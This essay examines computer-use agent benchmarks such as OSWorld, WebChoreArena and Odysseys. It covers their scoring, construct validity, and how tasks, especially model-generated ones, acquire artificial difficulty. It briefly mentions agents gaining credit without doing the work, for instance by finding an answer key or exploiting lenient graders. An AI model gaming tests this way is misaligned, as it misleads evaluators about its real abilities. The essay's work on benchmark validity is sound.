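# Benchmark realism and artificial difficulty in the evaluation of computer-use agents

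## What is a computer-use benchmark, and what is its score taken to show?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a browser or a desktop, usually by viewing screenshots, clicking and typing. A user might ask one to file an expense claim, tidy a presentation or find a rental car. Developers compare these agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every agent attempts under the same rules. A program or a model grades the results, and the resulting percentages serve as evidence of what AI can and cannot yet do.

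In 2024 the best agents failed most tasks that take a person two minutes. By 2026 they passed most of them, and benchmark makers had moved on to tasks that take a person an hour or more, many of them written or extended by language models. A long task can be hard because the work itself is hard, or because its author added sources to consult, rankings to produce and documents to write that no user would want. Such padding creates artificial difficulty, which neither serves the user's goal nor tests the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

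### The parts of a task

Much of the field's short history centers on one benchmark. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, using everyday programs such as the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice office suite. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the tasks one by one and gives this example: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

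That sentence is the task's instruction. The starting environment is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that evaluators can reset to a saved state before each attempt. A setup file puts the presentation on the machine and opens it in LibreOffice's slide editor, so the agent begins in the middle of somebody's work. Xie and colleagues chose this because people often want help partway through a job.

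The agent then works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, or a text listing of the elements on the screen (the accessibility tree), or both, and it returns a line of code that moves the mouse, clicks or types. It can also wait, declare the task finished, or declare it infeasible. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, and the correct response to those is to declare them infeasible.

A step budget caps the number of turns. Xie and colleagues allowed 15, which they judged enough for most tasks, but the choice has a large effect on scores. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the revised version of OSWorld, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. A low score under a tight budget may therefore only mean that the agent ran out of turns. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower with 100 steps (41.4%) than with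 50 (43.9%), but each figure comes from a single run, so the drop may be noise.

When the agent stops, a verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. In OSWorld this is usually a script that fetches something from the machine, such as a saved file or a browser setting, and compares it with what the task's author expected. Only the end state counts, so an agent that duplicates slides through the menu gets the same score as one that edits the file with a Python script. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) uses a similar design and illustrates it with a small task in which the agent must enter the June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and save the file. The grader opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that every other cell is unchanged, so an agent that gets the sum right but damages the rest of the sheet loses points.

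### How attempts become a score

For short tasks, each attempt passes or fails, and the score is the share of tasks passed (some OSWorld scripts also give a fraction for a partly correct result). Pass/fail grading works poorly when a task has dozens of parts. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the successor to OSWorld from the same University of Hong Kong group, points out that such grading gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and to one that does nearly everything but skips a final check.

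Their remedy is a rubric, a list of separately graded requirements for each task, with about 27 on average. A rubric yields two scores. Binary completion is the share of tasks with every requirement met, while the partial score is the average share of requirements met per task. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks with ten requirements each, and meets all ten in one and nine in the other. Its partial score is 95% and its binary completion is 50%. If $x_{ij}$ is 1 when the agent meets requirement $j$ of task $i$ and 0 otherwise, the partial score takes the mean of the $x_{ij}$ within each task and averages it over tasks, while binary completion does the same with their product. The product is 0 if any requirement is unmet and 1 otherwise, so it is never larger than the mean, and binary completion can never exceed the partial score on the same rubric.

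An agent's partial score can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes. The best agent in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 72.6% for that newer model on the same benchmark, which would be a much stronger result as a share of tasks completed than as an average of requirements met.

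Rubrics can also grade the steps an agent takes, as well as the end state it reaches. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and a language model trained to agree with human graders judges whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this measure and 83.4% on OSWorld. The subgoal score can be lower because an agent can reach the correct end state, which is what OSWorld grades, while missing steps that a grader of the process expected.

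### From a score to a claim about ability

Most people read benchmark scores to learn what agents can do. XLANG Lab and collaborators concluded from the 20.6% score above that current agents are still far from professional-level computer use. Xie and colleagues drew much the same conclusion from OSWorld in 2024. Concluding from a 20% score that agents cannot do this kind of work requires four assumptions, and the slides task is simple enough to show how each could be false.

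The task must be solvable. If the setup file failed to load the presentation, every agent would score zero regardless of ability.

The verifier must also grade correctly. For example, the expected file might have both copies at the end of the deck, while an agent places each copy right after its original. The instruction permits either placement, but a strict comparison with that file would fail the agent.

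The task must also be hard for the stated reason. If agents fail because they cannot guess where the user wants the copies, the score reflects guesswork more than skill with presentation software.

Finally, the task must resemble real work. An agent's failure to duplicate the last two slides forty times in alternating order is little evidence of whether it can give people the help they need, even if the task is solvable, correctly graded and a true test of careful clicking.

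A high score from a sound verifier shows that most of the tasks are solvable, because an agent has solved them. A low score doesn't show whether the tasks are solvable, so the makers of a hard benchmark need other evidence, typically from people who complete the tasks themselves. Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every OSWorld task. The students had not seen the tasks or the software before, took a median of 112 seconds per task, and succeeded on 72.36%. This is good evidence that most of the tasks work as intended, but over a quarter remain in doubt, since a student may have failed through inexperience or because the task was faulty.

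### OSWorld's climb from 12% to 90%

The best agent in the 2024 paper scored 12.24% using the accessibility tree, while the best score from screenshots alone was 5.80%. The first row below comes from that paper, and the others come from the official results that Yutori reproduces.

| Date | System | Step budget | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | 15 | 12.2% |
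| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 150 | 60.8% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts per task | 100 | 72.6% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 83.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 100 | 90.2% |

The top verified score as of August 7, 2026 was 90.2%, from a framework that wraps a model in extra software and lets it run code. The best result for a model working through the graphical interface alone was 86.0%, from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's figure for that model, which R&D World (2026) tabulated in June, was a percentage point lower.

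Some of this increase comes from looser conditions (larger budgets, coding tools and, in one case, ten tries per task), but most of it probably does not. In November 2025, GBOX Agent scored 64.2%, five times the 2024 record, within the original limit of 15 steps.

People read high scores as claims about ability too. 赵 (2026), in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, a news report from Hangzhou, quotes Sun Linjun, founder of the company with the record. Sun called 90% a recognised threshold, below which agents remain experimental and above which they are stable enough for industry. Whether the number can bear that reading depends on what the 361 tasks in the test ask for. (The official site, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, permits evaluators to leave out eight tasks that rely on Google Drive.)

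### Epoch AI's review of the tasks

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld when the best systems scored almost 70% on it. One author inspected and categorised every task, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample.

Epoch AI found the tasks largely realistic and representative of things people do on computers all the time, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. The use of Linux and LibreOffice instead of Windows and Microsoft Office seemed a minor problem. But the tasks are simple, and most are a fragment of some larger activity. The median task needs six basic actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only about 12% need more than 20. In one task of median length, the agent must fill the background layer of an already open image with green. In one of the longest, which takes 104 actions, it must grade a stack of multiple-choice exams and record the marks.

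The review also found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window where a user types text commands. In a further 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. A model can therefore gain many points by getting better at code, without improving at the graphical interface that people associate with "computer use". This hardly matters to a user who only wants a spreadsheet fixed, but it is important for anyone who reads the score as a measure of skill with a mouse.

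Ambiguous tasks also make the score harder to interpret. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. The two reviewers disagreed about whether this meant the box or the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a single group, so "first" is also unclear. Epoch AI was surprised by how often working out the intent was by far the hardest part of a task. It suggested that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since people passed 72%. But the true share could be higher, because a person can pass an ambiguous task by guessing correctly.

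About 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate that Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks. One of them asks about films on an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify. A score of 90% therefore leaves little room for further progress, and some of the remaining failures are probably due to errors in the benchmark. The highest achievable score is not exactly 90%, because overly lenient grading scripts pass some attempts that should fail and the maintainers keep repairing the benchmark.

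Those repairs create a new problem because they change the test. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten spent roughly two months on some 300 reported problems. Websites had blocked automated visitors or removed features a task relied on, and verifiers had rejected valid solutions. The lab says it mainly changed verifiers and edited instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI counts changes to most instructions in that release and to another 10% since. Either way, the 12% score from 2024 and the 90% score from 2026 come from somewhat different tests. About 10% of the tasks also use live web data, so they can become easier, harder or impossible without being edited.

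### The demand for longer tasks

A benchmark can no longer rank the leading models when they all score close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis had this problem in December 2026 with 52 office tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Three models scored 98%, and most of the points that the leaders lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. The company tried making tasks harder until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and amplifying the parts that agents had got wrong. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use, and the company published its findings instead of a benchmark.

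XLANG Lab instead made the tasks longer. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. The lab argues that high accuracy on short, self-contained tasks overstates progress, because real deployment requires long chains of dependent steps across several programs.

Making tasks like these by hand takes a lot of work. The original OSWorld took nine students about 1,800 hours, or roughly five hours per task, though a person can finish most of the tasks in a few minutes. Even after that work, XLANG Lab wrote when announcing the repairs that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". Longer tasks need more files, accounts and checks. Real examples are also scarce, since companies rarely publish workflows that contain private data. For *OSWorld 2.0*, the lab got good candidate tasks by interviewing practitioners,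 but the interviews were too costly to do many. Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks, because respondents struggled to judge how complex a task should be.

A language model has none of these constraints. It can generate hundreds of tasks in an afternoon, along with fictional emails, receipts and spreadsheets that expose no one's private data. XLANG Lab tried this too and quickly accumulated candidate tasks, but they had three recurring faults: unrealistic input files, shallow workflows that strung unrelated operations together, and grading that didn't account for other valid solutions and let agents earn credit without doing the work. The lab kept using the model for ideas, but trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks.

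## When is a task's difficulty artificial?

XLANG Lab complained that model-written tasks strung unrelated operations together. This criticism depends on a standard for what belongs in a task. Under the definition of artificial difficulty, a feature belongs if it serves the user's goal or helps test the intended ability.

A task's difficulty is artificial if removing the feature that causes it would change nothing except the score. If removing it would leave the user worse off, the feature is part of the job. If the user wouldn't mind, but the test would no longer exercise the ability its makers say it tests, the feature is part of the test.

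Whether a task's difficulty is artificial depends partly on what its makers claim to measure. In the earlier example, an agent must copy two slides forty times, which no presenter needs to do. If the makers claim to measure skill with presentation software, the extra difficulty is artificial because the fortieth copy tests nothing that the second did not. The repetition is justified, however, if they claim to measure accuracy over long, repetitive sequences.

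### Construct-irrelevant difficulty

Educational testers dealt with this problem long before anyone tested agents. They call what they want to measure, such as knowledge of history, a construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick described two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. It can leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores can depend on things unrelated to it. Construct-irrelevant difficulty is the second kind of failure, in which something unrelated to the construct makes the test harder. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers get low marks that understate what they know.

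Messick made an exception for scores used only to predict performance in a job that itself requires reading. In that case, reading skill is a legitimate part of what the test measures. The objection applies only when someone interprets the score as a measure of subject knowledge, so Messick treated validity as a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. In a benchmark for agents, the user's goal corresponds to the job, and the named ability to the construct.

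Messick admitted that people can disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. An examiner of mathematical knowledge might treat skill in communicating mathematical ideas as a contaminant, while the US mathematics teachers' council counted both as parts of a broader ability, "mathematical power". The broader the construct a test is meant to measure, the harder it is to rule anything out as irrelevant, and the constructs in agent benchmarks are very broad. If a benchmark's makers say they measure "long-horizon web use", almost any extra website is relevant.

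Some benchmark makers don't define the ability they are testing, so nobody can say whether a task's demands are irrelevant to it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applied construct validity to language-model benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), that review covered 445 benchmarks and found that more than half used a contested definition of the concept they measured, or none.

Messick worried mainly about difficulty that affects some people more than others, because it biases comparisons between them. In agent benchmarks, however, padding can lower every agent's score at once. If the drop is uniform, the ranking stays the same, so a company choosing between two models loses little. But the drop undermines any conclusion based on the absolute scores, such as that agents are far from professional competence.

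Artificial difficulty can also affect models unevenly. On *Odysseys*, a benchmark of 200 long web tasks on live sites (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 sent about two actions per turn on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 always sent one. Under a cap on turns, fifty unnecessary clicks would therefore use up about twice as much of Opus's budget as of GPT-5.4's.

Messick also described the opposite fault, construct-irrelevant easiness, in which stray clues let someone succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, an agent might find the answer key. A benchmark can have both faults, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

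### Long, dull, rare, vague and broken tasks

Several other properties can make agents fail without making a task's difficulty artificial. The most obvious is length. A tax return can take a day to complete, but the tax office requires every line. Tedium doesn't make the difficulty artificial either, since people have good reason to want an agent for dull work.

Rare tasks can also be genuine. In one Odysseys task, a Canadian living in Pittsburgh has a passport that expires in three months and wants to spend two weeks in Japan. Few people are ever in this position, but the renewal form, the processing time and the visa rules all affect whether this person can travel. A benchmark full of rare tasks is less realistic because it doesn't match what people usually ask for, but a task's rarity doesn't make its difficulty artificial.

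Vagueness can be realistic, because people often write vague requests, and an agent that copes with them is useful. The difficulty becomes artificial when a task author tries to make agents fail by removing a fact that a real user would have mentioned.

Finally, a broken task is one that agents cannot complete or that the verifier grades wrongly. *WebArena*, a widely used benchmark of simulated websites, has had both problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites a case in which the sites' rate limits stopped agents from solving tasks. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed and found faults in about 134 of them, 75 in the annotation and 59 in the grading. One task was to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating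 but was marked as failing because the expected answer was that the site couldn't sort by rating.

An artificially difficult task can still be solvable, clear and correctly graded, so the usual quality checks will pass it.

### Bercovich on good and bad reasons

The most detailed account of difficulty by a task reviewer is *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026). Ivan Bercovich is a senior reviewer for Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on the command line instead of the desktop. Its contributors have a strong incentive to make tasks hard, because the call for version 3.0 sought tasks on which the best models would succeed at most 30% of the time. The call also asked for work that someone would pay a person to do, but a contributor can reach the 30% target either by finding a hard problem or by adding artificial difficulty to an easy one.

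Bercovich therefore requires tasks to be difficult "for a good reason", and explains the phrase mostly through examples of bad reasons. One is trickiness, which Bercovich distinguishes from the difficulty of a subject like relativity. An author can make a task tricky by planting misleading hints, or by taking a request that agents handle well and deleting words until they fail.

Another bad reason for a task to be hard is format compliance. An agent might solve the problem but fail because it wrote a dollar sign where the verifier required a bare number. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, an earlier version of the guide, called this clerical difficulty. Bercovich agreed that models should get formats right every time, and objected only because Terminal-Bench is meant to measure something else, which is Messick's argument applied to engineering. A data-entry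 benchmark could fairly fail the agent for the same mistake.

The earlier guide also rejects making a task harder by adding more images to process, or more of the same material. Difficulty should be conceptual, meaning that the agent has to work out an approach and recover when something goes wrong. Bercovich's favourite task is installing Windows XP inside an emulator. The installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes, and much of the task is waiting, but the difficulty is genuine because the hard part is building a custom installation disc that answers every prompt the installer might show. If the agent misses one, the installer stops and waits for a click.

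Bercovich also criticises tasks that are "too wide", which require many small deliverables instead of the solution to one large problem. Many of these are several tasks joined together, so the agent has more chances to go wrong although no single part is hard. Keeping the whole process in one task is fair, however, when the author specifically wants to test how the agent coordinates the parts.

Bercovich doesn't say how to recognise the exception. A reasonable criterion is whether the parts constrain one another. When someone plans a wedding, the venue's free dates limit the choice of caterer and the guest list limits both, so a planner can handle each part well and still fail. One Odysseys task, by contrast, combines a recipe for Brussels sprouts, the product page of a cooking pot and a video about dishwasher installation. The three share a theme, because the user is setting up a kitchen,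 but the dishwasher video has no bearing on the other two, so the agent only has to remember to do everything.

These guidelines come from more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks. They are good evidence that each kind of bad difficulty occurs, but Bercovich doesn't count how often. The objection to width probably applies less to computer-use agents than to command-line ones, because an office assistant may spend a normal day on small deliverables, while engineers often face one deep problem.

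### Chores that people might really do

*WebChoreArena* is a good test of the definition because its makers wanted the tasks to be tedious. It has 532 tasks on four simulated sites, including a shop and a discussion forum. Miyai and colleagues define a chore as a series of routine operations that has a clear goal and is demanding because it requires a lot of memory, integration and calculation. In one chore, the agent adds up the comments on the top 40 posts of a forum. In another, it counts how many of a user's 600 most recent submissions went to each forum.

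People find this hard too. Eight students attempted one task from each template and got 50.2% right, compared with 48.3% for the best agent with GPT-5. Miyai and colleagues attribute the students' mistakes to missed instructions and miscounting rather than faulty questions, so people have good reason to delegate this kind of counting.

It is less certain that anyone wants these particular counts. Miyai and colleagues state that memory-heavy tasks are common in real life, but give no usage data. They also tested early task ideas on a Claude-based agent to find its limits, then used the results to refine the tasks. This favours tasks that agents fail over tasks that people need. A shop owner who wanted the average rating of a product line might well export the data instead of reading pages of reviews.

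Even so, most of the difficulty is not artificial. Miyai and colleagues say that memory is one of the abilities they measure, and tracking 600 posts requires it. The output rules are harder to justify. The agent must return the forum counts as a dictionary, sorted in descending order with ties in alphabetical order. A user would hardly care about the order of ties, but the verifier needs a predictable answer, so an agent can count everything correctly and still fail on formatting. This probably doesn't happen often, since the analysis of GPT-5's failures lists errors of counting, navigation, calculation and operation but has no category for formatting.

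*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a set of 130 web research tasks built by a team from Ohio State University and Amazon, treats realism and tedium as separate requirements. Each task must reflect a practical need and take a person at least five minutes, and its author must not combine unrelated steps to add complexity or to challenge AI systems. One task is to find five pieces of IKEA furniture that meet set criteria and fit a budget. Under the annotator instructions, a task need not defeat any particular AI product, which is a better rule than adjusting tasks to one agent's weaknesses.

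The results show that tedium alone can make a task hard. The team describes most of the tasks as conceptually straightforward, yet on a sample of 30 tasks, only 54% of people's attempts were fully correct. People visited an average of 110 web pages and took 18 minutes per task. One participant listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as a US institution. The best system in 2025 fully completed 28% of the tasks in the main test.

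Their check for realism is modest, though. Annotators, who were computer science students or professionals, had to imagine themselves or someone they knew doing the task, and the instructions allow some subjectivity because people's needs differ. This is decent evidence that the tasks are plausible, but little evidence of how common they are.

### Thirty stadiums and a Tesla

In the largest example task that Jang and colleagues print in full, a baseball fan wants to see a game at each of the 30 Major League stadiums in one summer. The agent must choose dates from the official schedule, favouring games with stars such as Shohei Ohtani. It must then compare flying with driving for each leg, find a hotel and a local place to eat near each stadium, and put everything in one document with running costs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero on all tasks of this kind, which involve 10 to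 30 venues.

The fan's goal requires visiting all 30 stadiums, so the task is not inflated, even though it looks that way. The stops also constrain one another, since a game in Seattle tonight limits which games the fan can reach tomorrow. Bercovich's exception covers this kind of coordination.

Some details do look like padding. The fan wants several schedule pages left open as "visible proof the dates are live". That helps a judge who works from screenshots, but a traveller would probably be satisfied with links in the document. The order of work is also odd. The agent picks a date for every stadium and then looks for the smartest sequence of stops, but someone really planning this trip would have noticed that the dates already fix the sequence.

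The turn limit also makes the zero scores harder to interpret. The task required 119 lookups (30 games, 29 legs, 30 hotels and 30 restaurants), but Jang and colleagues stopped agents after 100 turns. Opus took one action per turn, so even with good planning it could not have finished unless it found pages or scripts that answered many questions at once. Some limit is fair, since 100 turns already took Opus about half an hour and cost $2.50, but this one came from the evaluators rather than the fan.

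The Tesla task is much smaller, and Jang and colleagues rate it as medium difficulty. The user wonders whether they could manage the monthly payments on a Tesla Model 3 lease in Los Angeles. The agent looks up the lease price. It then finds at least three trailers on Craigslist for under $10,000 that the user could live in as a fallback, and a rental on Zillow with monthly rent close to the lease payment. Finally, it compares them all.

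Each lookup is ordinary, and the rental search even depends on the lease price. But the comparison hardly helps the user decide, because whether the payments are manageable depends on their income and other bills, which aren't in the request. Removing the trailers from the task wouldn't change what the user learns about the lease.

A reviewer who applied Mind2Web 2's rule against combining unrelated steps would probably reject this task. Someone with only a few hundred dollars might have to choose between spending it on a car and spending it on a home. Real people may also have searched for each of the three items, since Jang and colleagues built many of their tasks from recorded browsing sessions. But combining real searches doesn't necessarily produce a task that someone would actually need to do.

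Jang and colleagues want to measure work across several sites, and carrying a price from one site to another is an example of it, which partly justifies the trailers. However, they also present the tasks as realistic and draw conclusions about real web use from the scores, so the trailers add artificial difficulty. The trailers would be acceptable in a benchmark that was meant only to test memory across websites. The stadium task is far longer and harder than the Tesla task, but more of its difficulty comes from something a person might want.

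### The case for contrived tasks

A task can be contrived, meaning that no user would ever request it, without being artificially difficult. For example, psychologists have long tested memory with lists of meaningless syllables. Nobody needs to know these lists, but lists of familiar words would measure memory less cleanly because people could draw on what they already know.

OpenAI's *BrowseComp* is an example of this for agents. Its 1,266 questions typically have one short answer that is quick to check but may take hundreds of web pages to find. This makes grading easy, but *Mind2Web 2* criticises the design for "systematically deviating from the true user query distribution", while accepting that such benchmarks give valuable signals about some aspects of search.

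Hardly anyone needs a programming contest problem solved, but writing a program that solves one demonstrates skill with algorithms, and judges can check the program in seconds. Similarly, persistence in searching is useful to people who would never ask a BrowseComp question. If the benchmark is meant to test persistence, obscure answers are a fair source of difficulty.

Control also makes failures easier to explain. Miyai and colleagues argue that clear, reproducible tasks let them trace a failure to a specific ability, although such tasks have less real-world variety. They checked whether agents had reached the web page each task required. GPT-4o reached it in 81.1% of shopping tasks but completed only 4.3% of them, so it failed mainly at the chore itself rather than at finding the page.

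However, the isolation is imperfect. GPT-5 rarely made arithmetic mistakes, so many of its failures on tasks labelled "calculation" probably had other causes, such as miscounting or skipping pages.

Miyai and colleagues also used 70 more chores to test how well their results carry over to live websites. The table gives the same three models' success rates in both settings.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
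| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated sites | 48.3% | 36.8% | 3.4% |
| Live sites | 31.4% | 24.3% | 5.7% |

The models rank in the same order on live sites, but the two stronger ones score about a third lower there. Some of that drop may come from websites that block agents or change their content. The comparison covers only three models, and the live tasks were also chores written by the same team, so the results don't show how well the models handle requests from ordinary users. Still, the comparison suggests that a controlled benchmark can rank models correctly while giving the wrong idea of how often they will succeed elsewhere.

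Contrived tasks are therefore good evidence for claims about a specific ability under stated conditions. An agent that passes without taking a shortcut can, depending on the task, keep track of hundreds of items or search persistently. If an agent fails a task that isolates one ability, its developers know where to look for a weakness. Developers can also use such tasks to rank models on that ability and measure progress over time.

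The same scores cannot show what share of people's requests an agent would complete, or whether it is ready for a particular job. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. They were warning against reading too much into high scores, but the same caution applies to low scores, because an agent that fails a puzzle no client would bring may still be useful to a law firm.

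The laboratory defence doesn't apply to a task like the Tesla comparison. An agent can fail on the lease terms, the trailer listings, the rental search or the final summary, so a failed attempt doesn't show which ability the agent lacks. The task also doesn't represent a request that people are known to make. If a benchmark consists largely of such tasks, a low score shows that agents fail at those tasks, and any broader claim needs other evidence.

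## How does a simple request become a hard benchmark task?

Jang and colleagues published their process for turning browsing sessions into Odysseys tasks, including the prompts they gave the language model. Readers can therefore trace a request from someone's browser to the benchmark and see where the extra parts were added.

### From browsing history to journeys

The team recruited 248 people in the US and the UK through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant ran a desktop application that read their Chrome history and divided it into journeys, which are groups of page visits that Chrome's algorithm treats as one activity. For each journey, the participant picked the page that represented success and described the task as they would to an AI tool. This produced 2,380 labelled journeys.

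A language model then compared each label with the pages and judged 71.8% inaccurate. Some participants had been vague or had lumped several goals together. Others had described what they wanted instead of what the pages showed, such as "find a good laptop" when the journey contained a single product page. The model wrote a new label that matched the pages. The researchers reviewed each journey by hand and could keep the participant's label, use the model's or write their own. They discarded journeys that required a login, couldn't be completed or were of low quality, which left 696, or 29.2%.

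This makes the journeys easier to check, but it can remove the reason for them. A visit to one product page may be part of a larger goal, such as "Find a good laptop". When a new label describes only the visit, a later step has to supply a purpose, which may not be the one the person had. Excluding logins also removes email, banking and a lot of office work.

### Joining journeys into one request

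Most journeys are short and stay on one website. To build longer tasks, Jang and colleagues first grouped the journeys by topic. They converted each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and clustered the embeddings. They then linked clusters that were related but not nearly identical. For each new task, a program started from a random cluster, collected three to six related ones and drew 12 to 24 journeys from them. GPT-5.4 selected some of these journeys and arranged them into a single task.

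The program matches journeys by topic rather than by person, so it can join one participant's flight search to another's hotel and a third's rental car, even though none of them was planning the combined trip. This would explain why one task includes both a Tesla lease and trailers on Craigslist.

The program also sets the number of steps in advance. In the published example, GPT-5.4 must compose a hard task of exactly six steps from a menu that includes flights from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles, a hotel near an airport, a driving time and a rental car. The model may leave out menu items and may return nothing if no coherent task is possible, but it can't return a good four-step task when the target is six.

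Under the prompt, a task must have a single overall goal and each step should lead to the next, but only 30% of the steps must depend on an earlier result. A six-step task therefore needs only two dependent steps, and the other four can be separate errands on the same theme.

In the same response, GPT-5.4 wrote the request, the plan, the rubric and a score out of 5 for the coherence of its own work. The researchers rejected tasks that scored below 2. They also rejected tasks that used fewer than two websites, allowed each journey to appear in at most three tasks, and inspected every chained task themselves. The coherence threshold was so low that it was mostly up to the researchers to notice when a task's parts didn't belong together.

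The difficulty labels are based on the number of steps and web domains in a task. An easy task has at most five steps and covers fewer than three domains. A medium task has six to eight steps or covers at least four domains, and a hard task exceeds both limits. Under this rule, nine trivial lookups on five websites count as a hard task. A tax question that an accountant could not answer counts as easy if finding the answer takes two steps on an official site.

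### A rewrite that helps the grader

After the chaining, a language model rewrote the task prompts as conversational messages to a computer-use agent. It added named websites, concrete details such as zip codes and price ranges, and a first-person reason for the request. It also added what Jang and colleagues call "visual browser-proof requirements", such as keeping pages open in tabs, adding items to a cart or opening two pages side by side. The model then regenerated the rubric to match the new wording.

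The kitchen task described earlier, with its sprouts recipe, cooking pot and dishwasher video, illustrates the effect. The rewritten request connects the three lookups. The user wants to know the oven temperature to check that the cookware suits that kind of roasting. At the end, the agent must leave all three pages open so that the user can "compare everything visually afterward", although it is hard to see what a user would compare between a recipe, a pot and a plumbing video.

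The open tabs are there mainly for the grader, a language model that decides whether the agent met each requirement by looking at its screenshots and list of actions. If the user had only asked for an oven temperature, an agent could have answered from memory, and the screenshots might contain nothing to check the answer against. Requiring the agent to open the recipe puts the evidence on the screen. Jang and colleagues say that one purpose of the rewrite is to ensure that the criteria refer to "observable browser states".

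Users sometimes want tabs left open, for instance to compare photos of several hotels. But the grader receives every screenshot from the attempt, so it can usually see a page that the agent opened and later closed. Requiring the page to stay open until the end adds little evidence and gives the agent another way to fail.

The finished prompts average 272 words and range from 76 to 387, while the OSWorld request to duplicate two slides has 11 words. Some of the extra length is information an assistant would need, such as the user's citizenship in the task about a trip to Japan. Much of the rest specifies which sites to visit and in what order, and what to leave on the screen, details that someone who only wanted the result would have little reason to include.

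Chaining produced 90 of the 200 tasks. The researchers wrote another 30 based on their own real queries. The remaining 80 came from a separate process in which GPT-5.4 expanded one journey at a time. All 80 are hard, so they make up nearly three quarters of the benchmark's 109 hard tasks.

### One bagel order, broadened and then inflated

For those 80 tasks, GPT-5.4 went through all 2,380 journeys, not just the 696 that had passed the earlier filter. It used each journey as a seed and had to keep the person's goal, but not the website or the sequence of pages. If the seed was a tiny lookup, the model had to broaden it "one level up into the real decision the user likely cares about" and no further. For example, a question about whether Marriott has rentals in Taiwan could become a comparison of places to stay there on a future trip.

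One seed in the published prompt involves calculating the cost of an order from the menu of Apollo Bagels, a New York shop. The table shows how a request like this grows. Its wordings are illustrations and don't come from Odysseys.

| Version | Request | What the user gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | What would a dozen bagels and two tubs of cream cheese cost at Apollo Bagels? | The price of an order they have in mind |
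| Broadened | I need these for Saturday's breakfast. Would either of the other two bagel shops near me be cheaper? | A better choice of shop |
| More shops | Check ten shops across the city. | Very little, unless one of the distant shops is worth the trip |
| Ranking | Rank all ten by price, reviews and walking distance. | Possibly a better first choice, but nothing from the order of the other nine |
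| Evidence tabs | Keep all ten menus open in separate tabs. | One menu to order from and nine tabs to close |
| Memo | Write a decision memo in an online document explaining the ranking. | Nothing that a sentence in the reply wouldn't provide |

The broadened version takes more work than the seed because the agent has to read three menus instead of one. The extra work is useful because the answer could change where the user buys breakfast, but the broader question relies on a guess about what the user wants. A comparison doesn't help someone who has already eaten the bagels and wants to know what they owe a friend. Jang and colleagues allow for this by telling the model to keep the narrow question when that is clearly what the user needs.

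After that, the work grows much faster than the benefit. For the broadened request, the agent has to find three totals. To rank ten shops, it has to find ten totals, ten ratings and ten distances, then arrange the tabs and write the document. The user is still deciding which one shop to buy from.

A reviewer who considers the additions one at a time could easily miss this, because people do compare shops, read reviews and write memos. An office manager who must defend a weekly catering order to a finance department might even want all of them, except perhaps the tabs. But a language model can add such a manager to the prompt in one sentence, so a plausible motive in a synthetic task is weak evidence that the work is useful to anyone.

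In their standing instructions, Jang and colleagues warn GPT-5.4 against turning a small lookup into a "fake hard task" by adding ranking mechanics, evidence tabs or a decision memo. But in the message that accompanies each seed, they tell the model to default, for very small seeds, to a recommendation, a shortlist or a "decision memo with kept-open evidence tabs". This default encourages the kind of task shown in the last rows of the table, which the warning was meant to prevent, and a later screen then has to remove candidates that seem artificial.

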